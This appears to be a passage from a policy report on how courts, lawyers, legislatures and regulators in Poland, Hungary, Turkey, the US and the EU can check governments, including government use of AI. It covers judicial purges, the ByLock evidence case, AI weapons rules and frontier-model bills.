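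The inquiry succeeded only because the new majority was willing to ignore a court. Some of the officials who disobeyed American judges also said that the rulings were illegitimate. Poland's government had better support for its view, because two European courts had found the Tribunal or its panels unlawful. But the Strasbourg ruling on Xero Flor concerned a panel that included an understudy. If the Tribunal had drawn five-judge panels at random from its 15 members, about 26% would have included none of the three understudies. The government still rejected every ruling. According to Szczerbiak's *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?* (2026), it argued that the whole Tribunal was tainted because Przyłębska and Święczkowski had each become its president improperly.

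### After the elections

Voters removed both governments, but the new ones had very different powers to repair the courts.

| | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Election defeat | April 2026, after 16 years | October 2023, after 8 years |
| New government's share of seats | 70% | 54% |
| Share it needs | Two thirds, to amend the constitution | Three fifths, to override a presidential veto |
| Head of state | Parliament removed him in July 2026 | Ally of the former government |
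| Constitutional court in late 2026 | New majority is replacing its leadership | Two rival groups each claim to run it |

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 54% of the vote in Hungary on 12 April 2026, and an electoral system that favours the winner gave it 70% of the seats. Sadurski points out that Fidesz had won nearly the same shares in 2022. The system that had helped to entrench Fidesz also allowed Tisza to undo Fidesz's work quickly. Under a proportional system, Magyar would have fallen well short of two thirds of the seats, and Orbán's appointees could have obstructed him for years.

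### Hungary's fast repair

In June 2026 the new majority amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively and in practice stops Orbán from returning to the post, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by OSW, a Polish state-funded research centre. On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6 to remove President Tamás Sulyok, a former head of the Constitutional Court whom Magyar called Orbán's "puppet". Fidesz boycotted the vote. Magyar's government also moved to dismiss Polt.

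Two weeks later parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor whom Tisza had nominated, to the Constitutional Court. Critics said the rushed procedure resembled Orbán's, according to HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026). In August the court rejected three complaints by Fidesz against one of the new constitutional amendments because it had no power to decide them, as Novinky's *Ústavní soud dal Magyarovi zelenou, když odmítl stížnosti Orbánovy strany* (2026) reported. In 2013 Fidesz had itself taken away the court's power to review the content of amendments.

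Parliament was due to elect Baka president of Hungary on 11 August, according to *Ungarn auf Reformkurs* (Bayer, 2026). He would replace Sulyok, whose term the new majority had cut short by rewriting the constitution. Baka lost his own post in the same way in 2012. The cases differ, since Baka was a judge who lost his job for his opinions and Sulyok held a political office, but a future majority could copy the method.

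Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals perilous but necessary. Magyar has a practical reason to hurry, because Orbán never fully met the EU's conditions for releasing frozen funds, and Hungary will permanently lose some of that money if it misses a deadline. He also faces entrenched opponents and has little public money to spend, according to *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026). A fair test of his intentions would be whether he gives up powers that now suit him, for instance by requiring the opposition's agreement to appoint constitutional judges, as Hungary did before 2010.

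Surveillance would be another good test. It is unclear whether the new majority has repealed the 2025 facial recognition law, or whether a minister can still approve surveillance without a judge. This already matters, because investigators have visited Fidesz's data centre in an embezzlement case. If they ever want to search the party's messages, Fidesz will need the protection of an independent judge as much as Orbán's critics did.

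### Why Poland's repair has stalled

Tusk's coalition won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house in 2023, short of the 276 it needs to override a veto if every member votes. President Duda, who opposed its plans for the courts, sent its bills on the judicial council and the Constitutional Tribunal to the Tribunal itself for review in 2024, so the judges the government wanted to replace could rule on the law replacing them. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda in August 2025, is also close to PiS. That November he refused to promote 46 judges who had questioned the validity of other judges' appointments, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish President refuses PM Tusk’s nomination of judges* (2025).

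The status of the judges appointed under PiS is a harder problem than the vetoes. The University of Wisconsin–Madison puts their number at roughly 2,500. If their appointments are invalid, their judgments may be too. If each judge had decided 200 cases a year for five years, that would make 2.5 million rulings on divorces, debts and prison sentences, too many to reopen them all. But leaving every judge in place would reward the takeover and keep some whom PiS promoted for loyalty. The European courts have found the appointment procedure defective but have not said what Poland should do with everyone who went through it, many of whom were probably ordinary lawyers who wanted to become judges.

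Tusk's coalition at first refused to fill vacancies on the Tribunal but changed course in March 2026, and by September parliament had elected eight judges. Nawrocki swore in only three of them, citing doubts about the others' qualifications or the way parliament had elected them. The first four he rejected took their oaths before a notary in parliament, but the Tribunal turned them away. In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered the Tribunal to admit them, and the Tribunal replied that the court had no authority over the matter, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026).

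The constitution says that the judges take their oath before the president. In *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, Jaraczewski (2026) regards this as largely ceremonial. If he is right, a president who refuses the oath is claiming a veto over parliament's choice that the constitution does not give him. PiS replies that the text should be read literally, and that one of the five judges, Maciej Berek, was until recently a minister and close ally of Tusk. The objection to Berek is fair, because a government that complains about political judges should have found someone else.

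On 30 October the eight judges entered the Tribunal's building, protected by state security officers. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five who had not taken the oath before the president, claimed authority as the judge with the longest experience and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. Protesters gathered at the gates, and Święczkowski's supporters cut through the fence with a power tool. Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reported that Nawrocki, on his way to Senegal, turned his plane round.

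The new group then held a general assembly, which needs two thirds of the Tribunal's 15 judges, or ten. Only eight came. Their supporters subtracted the two suspended leaders and the last remaining understudy, which left 12 judges and a quorum of eight. The calculation works only if the suspensions were valid, and they depended on a judge whose own right to sit was in dispute. This approach may have been the only way past an obstructive president, but PiS could use similar reasoning against its opponents if it returned to power.

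### Where Poland stands in late 2026

On 18 November the Supreme Court sided with Nawrocki. It held that only judges who have sworn in the president's presence can issue valid Tribunal rulings, and that rulings take effect even if the government refuses to publish them. The government has left 85 rulings unpublished, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). The ruling against the Pegasus inquiry is probably among them, so by the Supreme Court's reasoning the committee may have worked without a legal basis for more than two years. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, called the Supreme Court's resolution invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it.

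Eight days later the Tribunal's disciplinary court, now under the new group's control, suspended Święczkowski for 12 months. He called the new judges "robed usurpers" and rejected the decision, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). By 4 December there was a plan to reform the Tribunal and clear 1,200 cases, according to Euronews' *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* (2026).

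Szczerbiak warns of "legal dualism", in which a court's authority depends on which party a person supports. Someone who challenged a police facial recognition system before the Tribunal today might win, but the police could then cite the Supreme Court to argue that the ruling was void because one of the five had sat on the panel. Under PiS the claimant would probably have lost. A claimant is better off now only if the officials who run the system choose to accept the ruling, and they may answer to a different government after the parliamentary election due in 2027.

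## Turkey: purged courts and prosecuted lawyers

In Turkey, judges and lawyers came under attack at the same time, whereas Poland's Law and Justice government suspended judges who defied it but mostly left defence lawyers alone. After a failed coup in July 2016, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government removed thousands of judges and prosecutors, and the remaining prosecutors charged more than a thousand lawyers. The courts then convicted tens of thousands of people of terrorism, many of them because an intelligence service had listed them as users of a messaging app.

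### The purge of the judges

On the night of 15 July 2016, soldiers tried to seize power and bombed parliament. More than 250 people died. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher living in the United States, whose movement ran schools and had many members in the police and the courts. The next day, the council that manages judges' careers suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, nearly a fifth of the total. Nobody could investigate that many people in a day, so officials must have had most of the names ready. Police also arrested two members of the Constitutional Court.

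A week later, an emergency decree let the council dismiss any judge it considered "linked to" a terrorist organisation, even without a conviction. About 4,000 judges and prosecutors eventually lost their posts. The government had a real problem, because Gülen's followers in the police and judiciary had earlier helped jail hundreds of army officers, partly on forged evidence. Turkey told the European Court of Human Rights that no democracy would keep a judge with ties to a terrorist group, but a judge could be "linked to" one without having done anything wrong. In 2021 the European Court held that Turkey had unlawfully detained 427 of the judges and prosecutors.

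The government recruited replacements quickly. Reuters calculated in 2020 that at least 45% of Turkey's roughly 21,000 judges and prosecutors had three years of experience or less. A 2017 constitutional change ended judges' right to elect members of the council and left the choice to the president and parliament. New judges owed their jobs to a council that had just dismissed thousands of their colleagues and could transfer any judge after an unwelcome ruling.

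### Defence lawyers as defendants

Emergency decrees let prison officers attend or record terrorism suspects' meetings with their lawyers. Judges could also remove a lawyer from such a case if prosecutors were investigating the lawyer. By 2019, prosecutors had charged more than 1,500 lawyers, according to lawyers' groups. Some of these lawyers may have been involved in Gülen's network, but Human Rights Watch found that prosecutors often treated work for a client as evidence against the lawyer.

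Pressure on judges added to the pressure on lawyers in the case of the Progressive Lawyers' Association, a left-wing group. Police arrested members of the group in September 2017, two days before the trial of two dismissed teachers they were due to defend. A year later an Istanbul court released 17 of the lawyers. The prosecutor objected, the court ordered their re-arrest within a day, and new judges took over the case. Those judges convicted 18 lawyers in March 2019. One of them, Ebru Timtik, died in 2020 after 238 days on a hunger strike for a fair trial.

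The US orders against law firms threatened the income of firms whose clients had federal contracts. The threat of prison works on any lawyer, including those without such clients.

### How a list of app users became proof of terrorism

ByLock was a free encrypted messaging app that anyone could download from Google's app store between 2014 and early 2016. Turkey's National Intelligence Agency got into its server in Lithuania in early 2016, copied the data, and concluded that only Gülen's followers used the app. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) describes how the agency and other officials turned the data into a list of suspects:

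- They identified the nine internet addresses that ByLock's server used.
- They searched the records of Turkish phone and internet companies for connections to those addresses.
- They matched each connection to the subscriber whose phone or home line appeared to have made it.

Mobile customers often share an internet address, so the last step depended on accurate company logs. In November 2014 ByLock's administrator blocked many Turkish addresses, which pushed users towards services that hide a connection's origin. After that, investigators could identify people from the records only when those services briefly failed.

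The figures that emerged were hard to reconcile:

| Number | What it counted |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | Installations from Google's store |
| 500,000 to 1 million | Downloads advertised by other websites |
| 215,092 | Registrations found on the server |
| 129,862 | Users on the agency's list of March 2017 |
| 11,480 | People whom the authorities took off the list in December 2017 |

The 11,480 people had never chosen to use ByLock. Other apps on their phones, including one for playing music, had secretly connected them to its server. Their number is equivalent to about one in eleven of the names on the March list. A defence lawyer and independent forensic experts helped expose the mistake, but some of those affected had already spent months in jail.

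The agency had good reasons to be suspicious of ByLock. Users needed no phone number to register, they had to exchange codes before they could talk, and Gülen's private secretary held one of the first hundred accounts. Most of the messages the agency decrypted concerned the movement, which may well have built the app for itself. But Turkish courts treated anyone who had used ByLock as a member of an armed terrorist organisation, even though the crime of membership requires intent.

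The police were also using the list before any judge had examined the data. They had the data by May 2016, but a court first ordered an examination in December. In October, the deputy president of the council that was dismissing judges publicly called ByLock "our strongest evidence". Judges who doubted the list would have been contradicting an official with power over their careers.

### What the defence could not check

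A court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, to six years and three months in prison. The main evidence was his alleged use of ByLock, supported by a bank account and his membership of a lawful trade union and a teachers' association. He told police he had never heard of the app. His defence asked for the ByLock server's raw data, an independent examination of it, and the content of his messages.

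The Turkish courts did not say why he could not have the raw data. The government explained only later, in the European Court, that it could not separate one user's data without processing the whole set, which held information about many other suspects. The appeal court called an expert, who looked only at reports already in the file. Officials took a hash of the data, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals later changes, but only after the agency had held the data for months, so the hash could not show whether anyone had altered the data before then.

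The appeal court asked the police for Yalçınkaya's messages but ruled without waiting for them. The messages arrived in October 2020, nearly two years after his conviction became final. He had six contacts. He had sent one message, a greeting with his own name, and received one greeting from another teacher. The file also included emails praising the Gülen movement or criticising the government. He had probably used ByLock, despite his denial, but nothing in this material showed him joining or helping a violent group.

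In September 2023 the European Court found that Turkey had violated Yalçınkaya's rights to a fair trial and to freedom of association, and the rule against punishment without law. The Turkish courts had made guilt almost automatic for ByLock users, without examining what each person knew or intended. The European Court accepted that a state may sometimes have to withhold raw data, but said that judges must examine the evidence more closely themselves when the defence cannot test it. It did not rule on whether the Turkish courts were independent, because Yalçınkaya had criticised the judiciary in general and not the judges who tried him.

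The same principle would apply to a suspect identified by an AI model. The ByLock list came from a series of matching steps that an expert with the logs could have repeated. If a model had inferred membership from people's contacts and writing, the defence would have needed the model as well as the data. Judges who did not press the agency for the logs would probably not have demanded the model either.

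### Rulings that other courts refused to follow

About 8,500 similar complaints were pending before the European Court when it ruled, and it told Turkey to fix the underlying problem. Erdoğan called the judgment the last straw. A Kayseri court retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again in 2024. The Arrested Lawyers Initiative (2025), a group that campaigns for prosecuted lawyers, says the Kayseri court repeated its earlier findings without addressing the violations the European Court had found.

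The Council of Europe Committee of Ministers, the committee of governments that supervises the European Court's judgments, responded gently. In its decision *H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025), it welcomed examples of Turkish courts, especially the top appeal court, properly examining intent, and asked Turkey for more information by June 2026. Those examples suggest that defendants whose cases are still open may fare better, but people with final convictions have gained little. In December 2025 the European Court found violations in cases covering another 2,420 complaints, according to TRNEWS's *The European Court of Human Rights December 16, 2025 Judgments on Türkiye* (2025).

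Turkish courts have also defied the Constitutional Court. Can Atalay, a lawyer, was serving 18 years over the 2013 protests about Istanbul's Gezi Park when voters elected him to parliament in May 2023. In October the Constitutional Court ruled that keeping him in prison violated his rights, since members of parliament have immunity. The Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest court for criminal cases, refused to follow the ruling and filed a criminal complaint against the constitutional judges who had voted for it.

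The Court of Cassation argued that immunity does not cover crimes against the constitutional order, and that the Constitutional Court had acted as an appeal court. The immunity argument is serious, but Turkey's constitution makes the Constitutional Court's decisions binding on every other court. The Constitutional Court ruled for Atalay again in December, and the Court of Cassation refused again. Parliament took away his seat in January 2024. A third ruling, published that August, held that the removal had no legal effect, but parliament did not restore the seat.

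The Constitutional Court's rulings for Atalay show that judges can still rule against the government even when presidents and parliaments from Erdoğan's party chose almost all of them. But the government did not need to win there as long as another high court would ignore the rulings. The Constitutional Court has itself been lenient about rulings from the European Court of Human Rights. It found no violation when a trial court kept a prisoner in jail after the European Court had ruled for him, reasoning that trial courts have discretion over release, according to bianet's *Constitutional Court finds no violation in failure to implement ECtHR judgment*.

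### The government and the bar associations

Turkish lawyers must belong to a bar association, and the big-city associations have often criticised Erdoğan. In July 2020 parliament allowed rival associations in any province with more than 5,000 lawyers, provided that 2,000 signed up. The same law cut the big cities' votes in the national union of bars. Under the old formula, the Istanbul Bar Association would now send about 225 delegates to the union's assembly. Under the new one it sends about 16, while the smallest bar sends three.

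The government said it wanted pluralism, which was a reasonable aim because membership is compulsory and conservative lawyers felt ignored by the big bars. But pluralism did not require the change in voting, and a lawyer's choice of bar could now reveal their politics to a judge. Lawyers protested for almost two weeks, according to Oder's *Attacking the Bar Associations*, and 78 of the 80 bars opposed the plan. The Constitutional Court upheld the law.

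The law has not given the government control of the profession. Daily Sabah reported that at the end of 2025 Istanbul's second bar had 3,979 members, while the original bar had 67,463. Even under the new voting rules, Erinç Sağkan, a critic of the government, was elected president of the national union of bar associations in December 2021. He beat Metin Feyzioğlu, who had grown close to Erdoğan and later became an ambassador.

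In December 2024 the Istanbul Bar called for an investigation into the deaths of two Kurdish journalists in an air strike in northern Syria. Prosecutors said the two belonged to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey lists as terrorist, and that calling them journalists was terrorist propaganda. The prosecutors sought up to 12 years in prison for the bar's president, İbrahim Kaboğlu, and ten board members, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *İstanbul Bar president, board members acquitted in terrorism propaganda case*.

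In March 2025 a civil court removed the whole board of the Istanbul Bar for exceeding the bar's mandate. According to bianet's *Court removes İstanbul Bar board over statement on killed Kurdish journalists*, the court refused to hear witnesses or ask the national union for its opinion. The board appealed and stayed in office. *İSTANBUL BAROSU'NA BİR KEZ DAHA BERAAT!* (Oruç, 2026) reports that the criminal court acquitted all eleven defendants on 9 January 2026 and that an appeal court rejected the prosecutors' challenge that October. One of the eleven, Fırat Epözdemir, had also spent four months in jail on a separate terrorism charge, and a court acquitted him of it in late January 2026.

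So Turkish judges can still acquit in a political case, although no one can say how much the foreign lawyers watching the trial influenced them. Even so, the prosecution occupied the bar's leaders for most of their term. Three days after the appeal ruling became public, Kaboğlu lost the bar's election to Ümit Kocasakal, by 23.5% to 34%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul Bar Association elects new president*. Kocasakal is a former president of the bar who once sought to lead the main opposition party, so the bar did not come under a government ally.

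The legal scholar Umut Türem argues in *Professional Liquidation in the Context of Autocratic Legalism* (2025) that a new leader who wants to dismantle the old state will try to take over the associations of professions historically tied to it, as well as the courts. The 2020 law fits this account. Türem adds that policies with other aims can also weaken a profession. Turkey opened law schools rapidly, and the large number of new graduates divided lawyers and left many younger ones apathetic, which made the deliberate attacks easier.

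Turkey had more than 206,000 lawyers in 2025, nearly five times as many as in 1998, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *One lawyer per 430 in Türkiye*. But Portugal and Spain have more lawyers per person, and their governments have not taken over the profession, so the number of lawyers alone cannot explain Turkey's case. A better test of Türem's argument would compare how often younger and older lawyers vote in bar elections or take political cases. The 2020 protests and Sağkan's victory suggest that "liquidation" is too strong a word.

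### When lawyers resist and when they serve the government

Lawyers have both resisted governments and helped them, often in the same country. Kathryn Hendley leads the Lawyers and Declining Democracy project, which compares lawyers in countries including Russia, China, Poland, Brazil and the United States. In the interview *Why Study Lawyers Amidst Democratic Decline* (2025), Hendley divides lawyers into those who resist, those who help the government and those who stay out of it. In Russia, state lawyers carry out Vladimir Putin's policies, a minority of defence lawyers resist, and most lawyers in private practice do neither.

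Fear only partly explains why lawyers help repressive governments. Many lawyers in authoritarian states learn to see themselves as technicians who apply the rules, so they can draft a repressive decree without feeling responsible for it. Hendley also finds that bar associations tend to speak up less as repression grows, but the Istanbul Bar, an exception, criticised the government eight years after the purge.

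Terence Halliday, Lucien Karpik and Malcolm Feeley study the "legal complex", meaning judges, lawyers, prosecutors and law professors who act together on an issue. Their work suggests that when these groups unite, they tend to fight for limits on state power and basic civil liberties. Lawyers did so in Pakistan even though, according to Pavone's *Lawyering in Hard Places* (2024), the president of the Supreme Court bar had promised loyalty to the military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, in return for funding. After Musharraf suspended the chief justice in 2007, lawyers boycotted courts and marched for much of the next two years, and the chief justice returned to office for good in 2009.

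An attack on a respected judge can evidently unite lawyers, as it also did in Poland, but Turkey's purge did not. Many lawyers had little sympathy for the dismissed judges because they remembered the trials that Gülen's supporters had run. After the coup attempt, anyone who defended those judges also risked being seen as a Gülen supporter. The purge also replaced people who might later have protected lawyers. A government that can brand its targets as terrorists may therefore face much less resistance from the profession, though a handful of countries is too few to establish a rule.

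### What a lawyer can still do in a hopeless court

Kieran McEvoy, Louise Mallinder and Anna Bryson conducted 131 interviews, mostly with lawyers committed to a political cause, in Cambodia, Chile, Israel, Palestine, South Africa and Tunisia. Pavone's review of their book and Hendley's account of Russia describe several ways lawyers can be useful when the judge will not rule for the client.

Some Russian defence lawyers look for steps that the police skipped. A court may then return a little-known protester's case for more investigation, which usually ends the case. This helps people the government does not much care about, but it does nothing for a famous dissident. Tunisian lawyers under the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali instead used political trials to denounce the regime to journalists and foreign observers, and did not expect to persuade the judge.

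Lawyers can also refuse to take part in trials. In 1989, lawyers in Gaza went on strike for a year against Israeli military courts, where the conviction rate exceeded 99%. A strike prevents a court from making its trials look fair, but it leaves defendants without lawyers, so the decision to strike should depend heavily on what the defendants want.

Chilean lawyers filed 8,700 petitions for prisoners under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, and judges granted ten. But the lawyers had collected evidence and testimony that others used after the dictatorship ended. Similarly, Yalçınkaya's defence asked for the ByLock data at every stage, and the European Court based much of its fair trial ruling on requests that Turkish judges had left unanswered. These cases suggest that lawyers facing an AI system may gain from asking in writing for its error rates and records, even if they expect the judge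 to refuse. They could also request an order to preserve the records, because an agency can quickly delete a model's logs, while witnesses may still remember events after a government falls.

The interviews are better evidence of what lawyers tried than of how well it worked. Pavone notes that the book contains less about the lawyers' effect on events, and most of the people interviewed were on the pro-democracy side.

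In March 2025 the Council of Europe adopted the Convention for the Protection of the Profession of Lawyer, which opened for signature that May. States that join must let lawyers meet clients in private, protect the independence of bar associations, and ensure that lawyers do not suffer for being identified with their clients. Countries outside Europe can join. The convention takes effect once eight states have ratified it, and a group of experts monitors compliance.

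The convention's rules directly address recorded prison meetings and the removal of a bar's board. Practice Source's *Why Lawyers Are Under Attack Around the World* (2026) calls the convention especially timely, and it may help lawyers in countries that would be embarrassed to break it. But it creates no court, and Turkey did not sign it on the first day. Turkey has been bound by the European Convention on Human Rights since 1954, yet it reconvicted Yalçınkaya after he won his case against Turkey.

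## Legislatures, regional governments and oversight bodies

Parliaments, state governments and official watchdogs can limit what a national executive does with AI, sometimes without a judge. Turkey's parliament could have ended Can Atalay's case by obeying the Constitutional Court, but Erdoğan's party and its allies held the majority and stripped Atalay of his seat. How much these bodies help depends on whether anyone can enforce their rules and how easily the executive can remove them.

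### Limits in the US defence bill

Every year for more than six decades, Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces. Legislators attach other measures to it because presidents rarely want to veto it. Trump vetoed the act for 2021, and Congress overrode the veto within ten days.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026, three months after Anthropic sued. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would:

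- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and weapons that an operator can supervise and stop;
- make the Pentagon keep records of the data and logic that a system uses to select targets;
- create a register of failures and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never clearly defined the phrase. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive alone, while repealing a statute takes both chambers and normally the president's signature. The record-keeping rule might matter more in the long run because it would give a committee, an inspector or a judge records to examine, which the Hague court did not have for SyRI. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons, and the office that would test them faces a proposed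 budget cut of two thirds.

The committee came closer to Amodei's limit on weapons than to his limit on surveillance. Its draft mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its protections for Americans are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* reported that one of those bills, Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, covers surveillance systems as well as weapons.

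No proposal to narrow the supply-chain statutes seems to have got as far as the weapons rules. One sentence might be enough, for instance a provision saying that openly stated contract terms are not a supply-chain risk. Katsas's majority was interpreting a statute, so Congress could reverse that part of the ruling with an ordinary law. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would instead add to the defence secretary's powers, directing him to write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

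By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The bill does not appear to be law yet, and the chambers could still drop the AI rules when they agree on a final text.

If the rules pass and the Pentagon ignores them, hardly anyone could sue. A person injured abroad by an autonomous weapon has almost no way to bring a case in an American court. Congress would have to use its own powers, the strongest of which is control of money. The defence act of December 2025 held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on boats. Subpoenas are slower, because Congress may have to go to court if an official refuses to testify. The House subpoenaed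 Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. WilmerHale, which represents Anthropic, expects more investigations and advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government in its client alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A committee may learn more from the companies than from the Pentagon, because a company cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. A company with classified contracts would still have to answer many questions in private.

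### Three bills that would let the government block a model

Three frontier AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
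| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | Government must approve each advanced model first | Government sets binding standards and can block models |
| Stage reached | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |

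None of these bills is close to passing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September, but none had reached the House floor. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

These bills mainly address dangerous models and would restrain a government's own misuse of AI only indirectly. Outside testers with full access to a model might discover that somebody had secretly retrained it to report its users. But the July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) let a developer postpone its public report on a model that it supplied confidentially for national security, provided it sent the report to the regulator, an under secretary whom the commerce secretary would appoint. A special model for an intelligence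 agency could therefore have escaped scrutiny by anyone outside the executive branch.

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against a company the president dislikes. If a new model would earn its developer $30 million a day, a 90-day delay in approval would cost the company $2.7 billion, more than thirteen times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. Officials could press for changes to contract terms by asking for more tests, without ever mentioning the terms. A court can order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably, but judges are reluctant to hurry a safety review, and the company would have to prove that the safety concern was a pretext.

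Yet the executive already has much of this power. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). That month the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democrat sponsoring a bill to require an off-switch for AI systems, says the two models' hacking abilities were so advanced that the department had to use an export law to shut them down. Nothing suggests that the suspension was revenge for Anthropic's lawsuits, and the danger may well have been real. But the government was fighting the company in two courts at the time, and outsiders had little chance to check its reasons for the suspension.

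The administration has since adopted a framework for reviewing models that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so even the range of models it covered was unclear. A company can hardly persuade a judge that officials broke rules that nobody outside government has read. A licensing statute could give the executive less leverage than this framework does if it published the tests, set deadlines and required written reasons that a court could review quickly. But deadlines might force an understaffed regulator to let a dangerous model through. Making officials go to court for more time would be safer than approving the model automatically when a deadline passes.

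The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and describe its emergency power as "targeted", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those protections would depend on courts, as would a company's defence against another of the bill's powers, which lets the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. The regulator could use that power to slow a dangerous race, or to handicap one developer but not its rivals.

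Developers also have commercial reasons to resist regulation, so their warnings about abuse deserve some suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### What US states can do

A state cannot regulate the federal government. The Supreme Court established this in 1819, when it stopped Maryland from taxing a federal bank. If California banned AI surveillance of its residents, the ban would bind California's police but not the FBI.

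States can refuse to help the federal government, though. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme. States can often decline to share their driving licence photographs, licence-plate records and benefit files, which are useful for training or running surveillance systems. Controlling the data in practice is harder. In August 2025 Illinois officials found that Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate cameras, had let the US border agency search Illinois data despite a state law against sharing such data for immigration enforcement.

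States can also regulate the companies that supply federal agencies. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, and civil liberties groups sued the company under an Illinois law on biometric data. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to the police in Illinois, but federal agencies could still use the database.

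California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. These laws might reveal that a model has been stolen or badly altered, but they don't control what a federal agency does with a model it has lawfully bought.

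State attorneys general can quickly sue the federal government when it harms their states. On 7 February 2025 nineteen of them challenged DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment system. The states had standing because the system holds their bank details, and a judge blocked the access early the next morning. Later rulings gave DOGE staff access once they had training, so the states mainly won conditions on access.

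Federal law can also limit state attorneys general. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have let them receive incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the states' cases would have had to wait until the federal case ended. An administration that wanted to protect a cooperative developer could have delayed the states by filing a weak case and pursuing it slowly. The text has since changed, and this rule may no longer be in it.

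Congress can override state laws on AI developers, and the president has tried to weaken them without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he still needs a judge or Congress to block one. As recently as September, a Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

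### The EU AI Act and its military exemption

The EU's AI Act sets limits on governments that no American statute matches. Besides restricting live facial recognition by police, it has since February 2025 banned:

- social scoring that leads to unjustified bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
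- using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for police.

Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the EU's AI Act may complain to a national regulator, without having to prove personal harm. But each country appoints its own regulators and decides whether they can fine its public bodies. A government that controls its regulator can leave complaints unanswered. The European Commission may then have to take that government to the EU's Court of Justice, which takes time, as it did in the case of Poland's disciplinary chamber. Still, no national government can repeal the Act alone, because changing the law takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of governments.

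The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. If police later use such a system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. The exemption still leaves a wide gap. Hungary's secret services used Pegasus under a national security law, so an AI system used only to sort the messages they intercepted would probably have been exempt.

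Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that because of the exemption, the Anthropic fight could not have happened the same way in Europe. A European developer that refused a military use would rely on its contract and would have no designation to challenge or regulator to appeal to.

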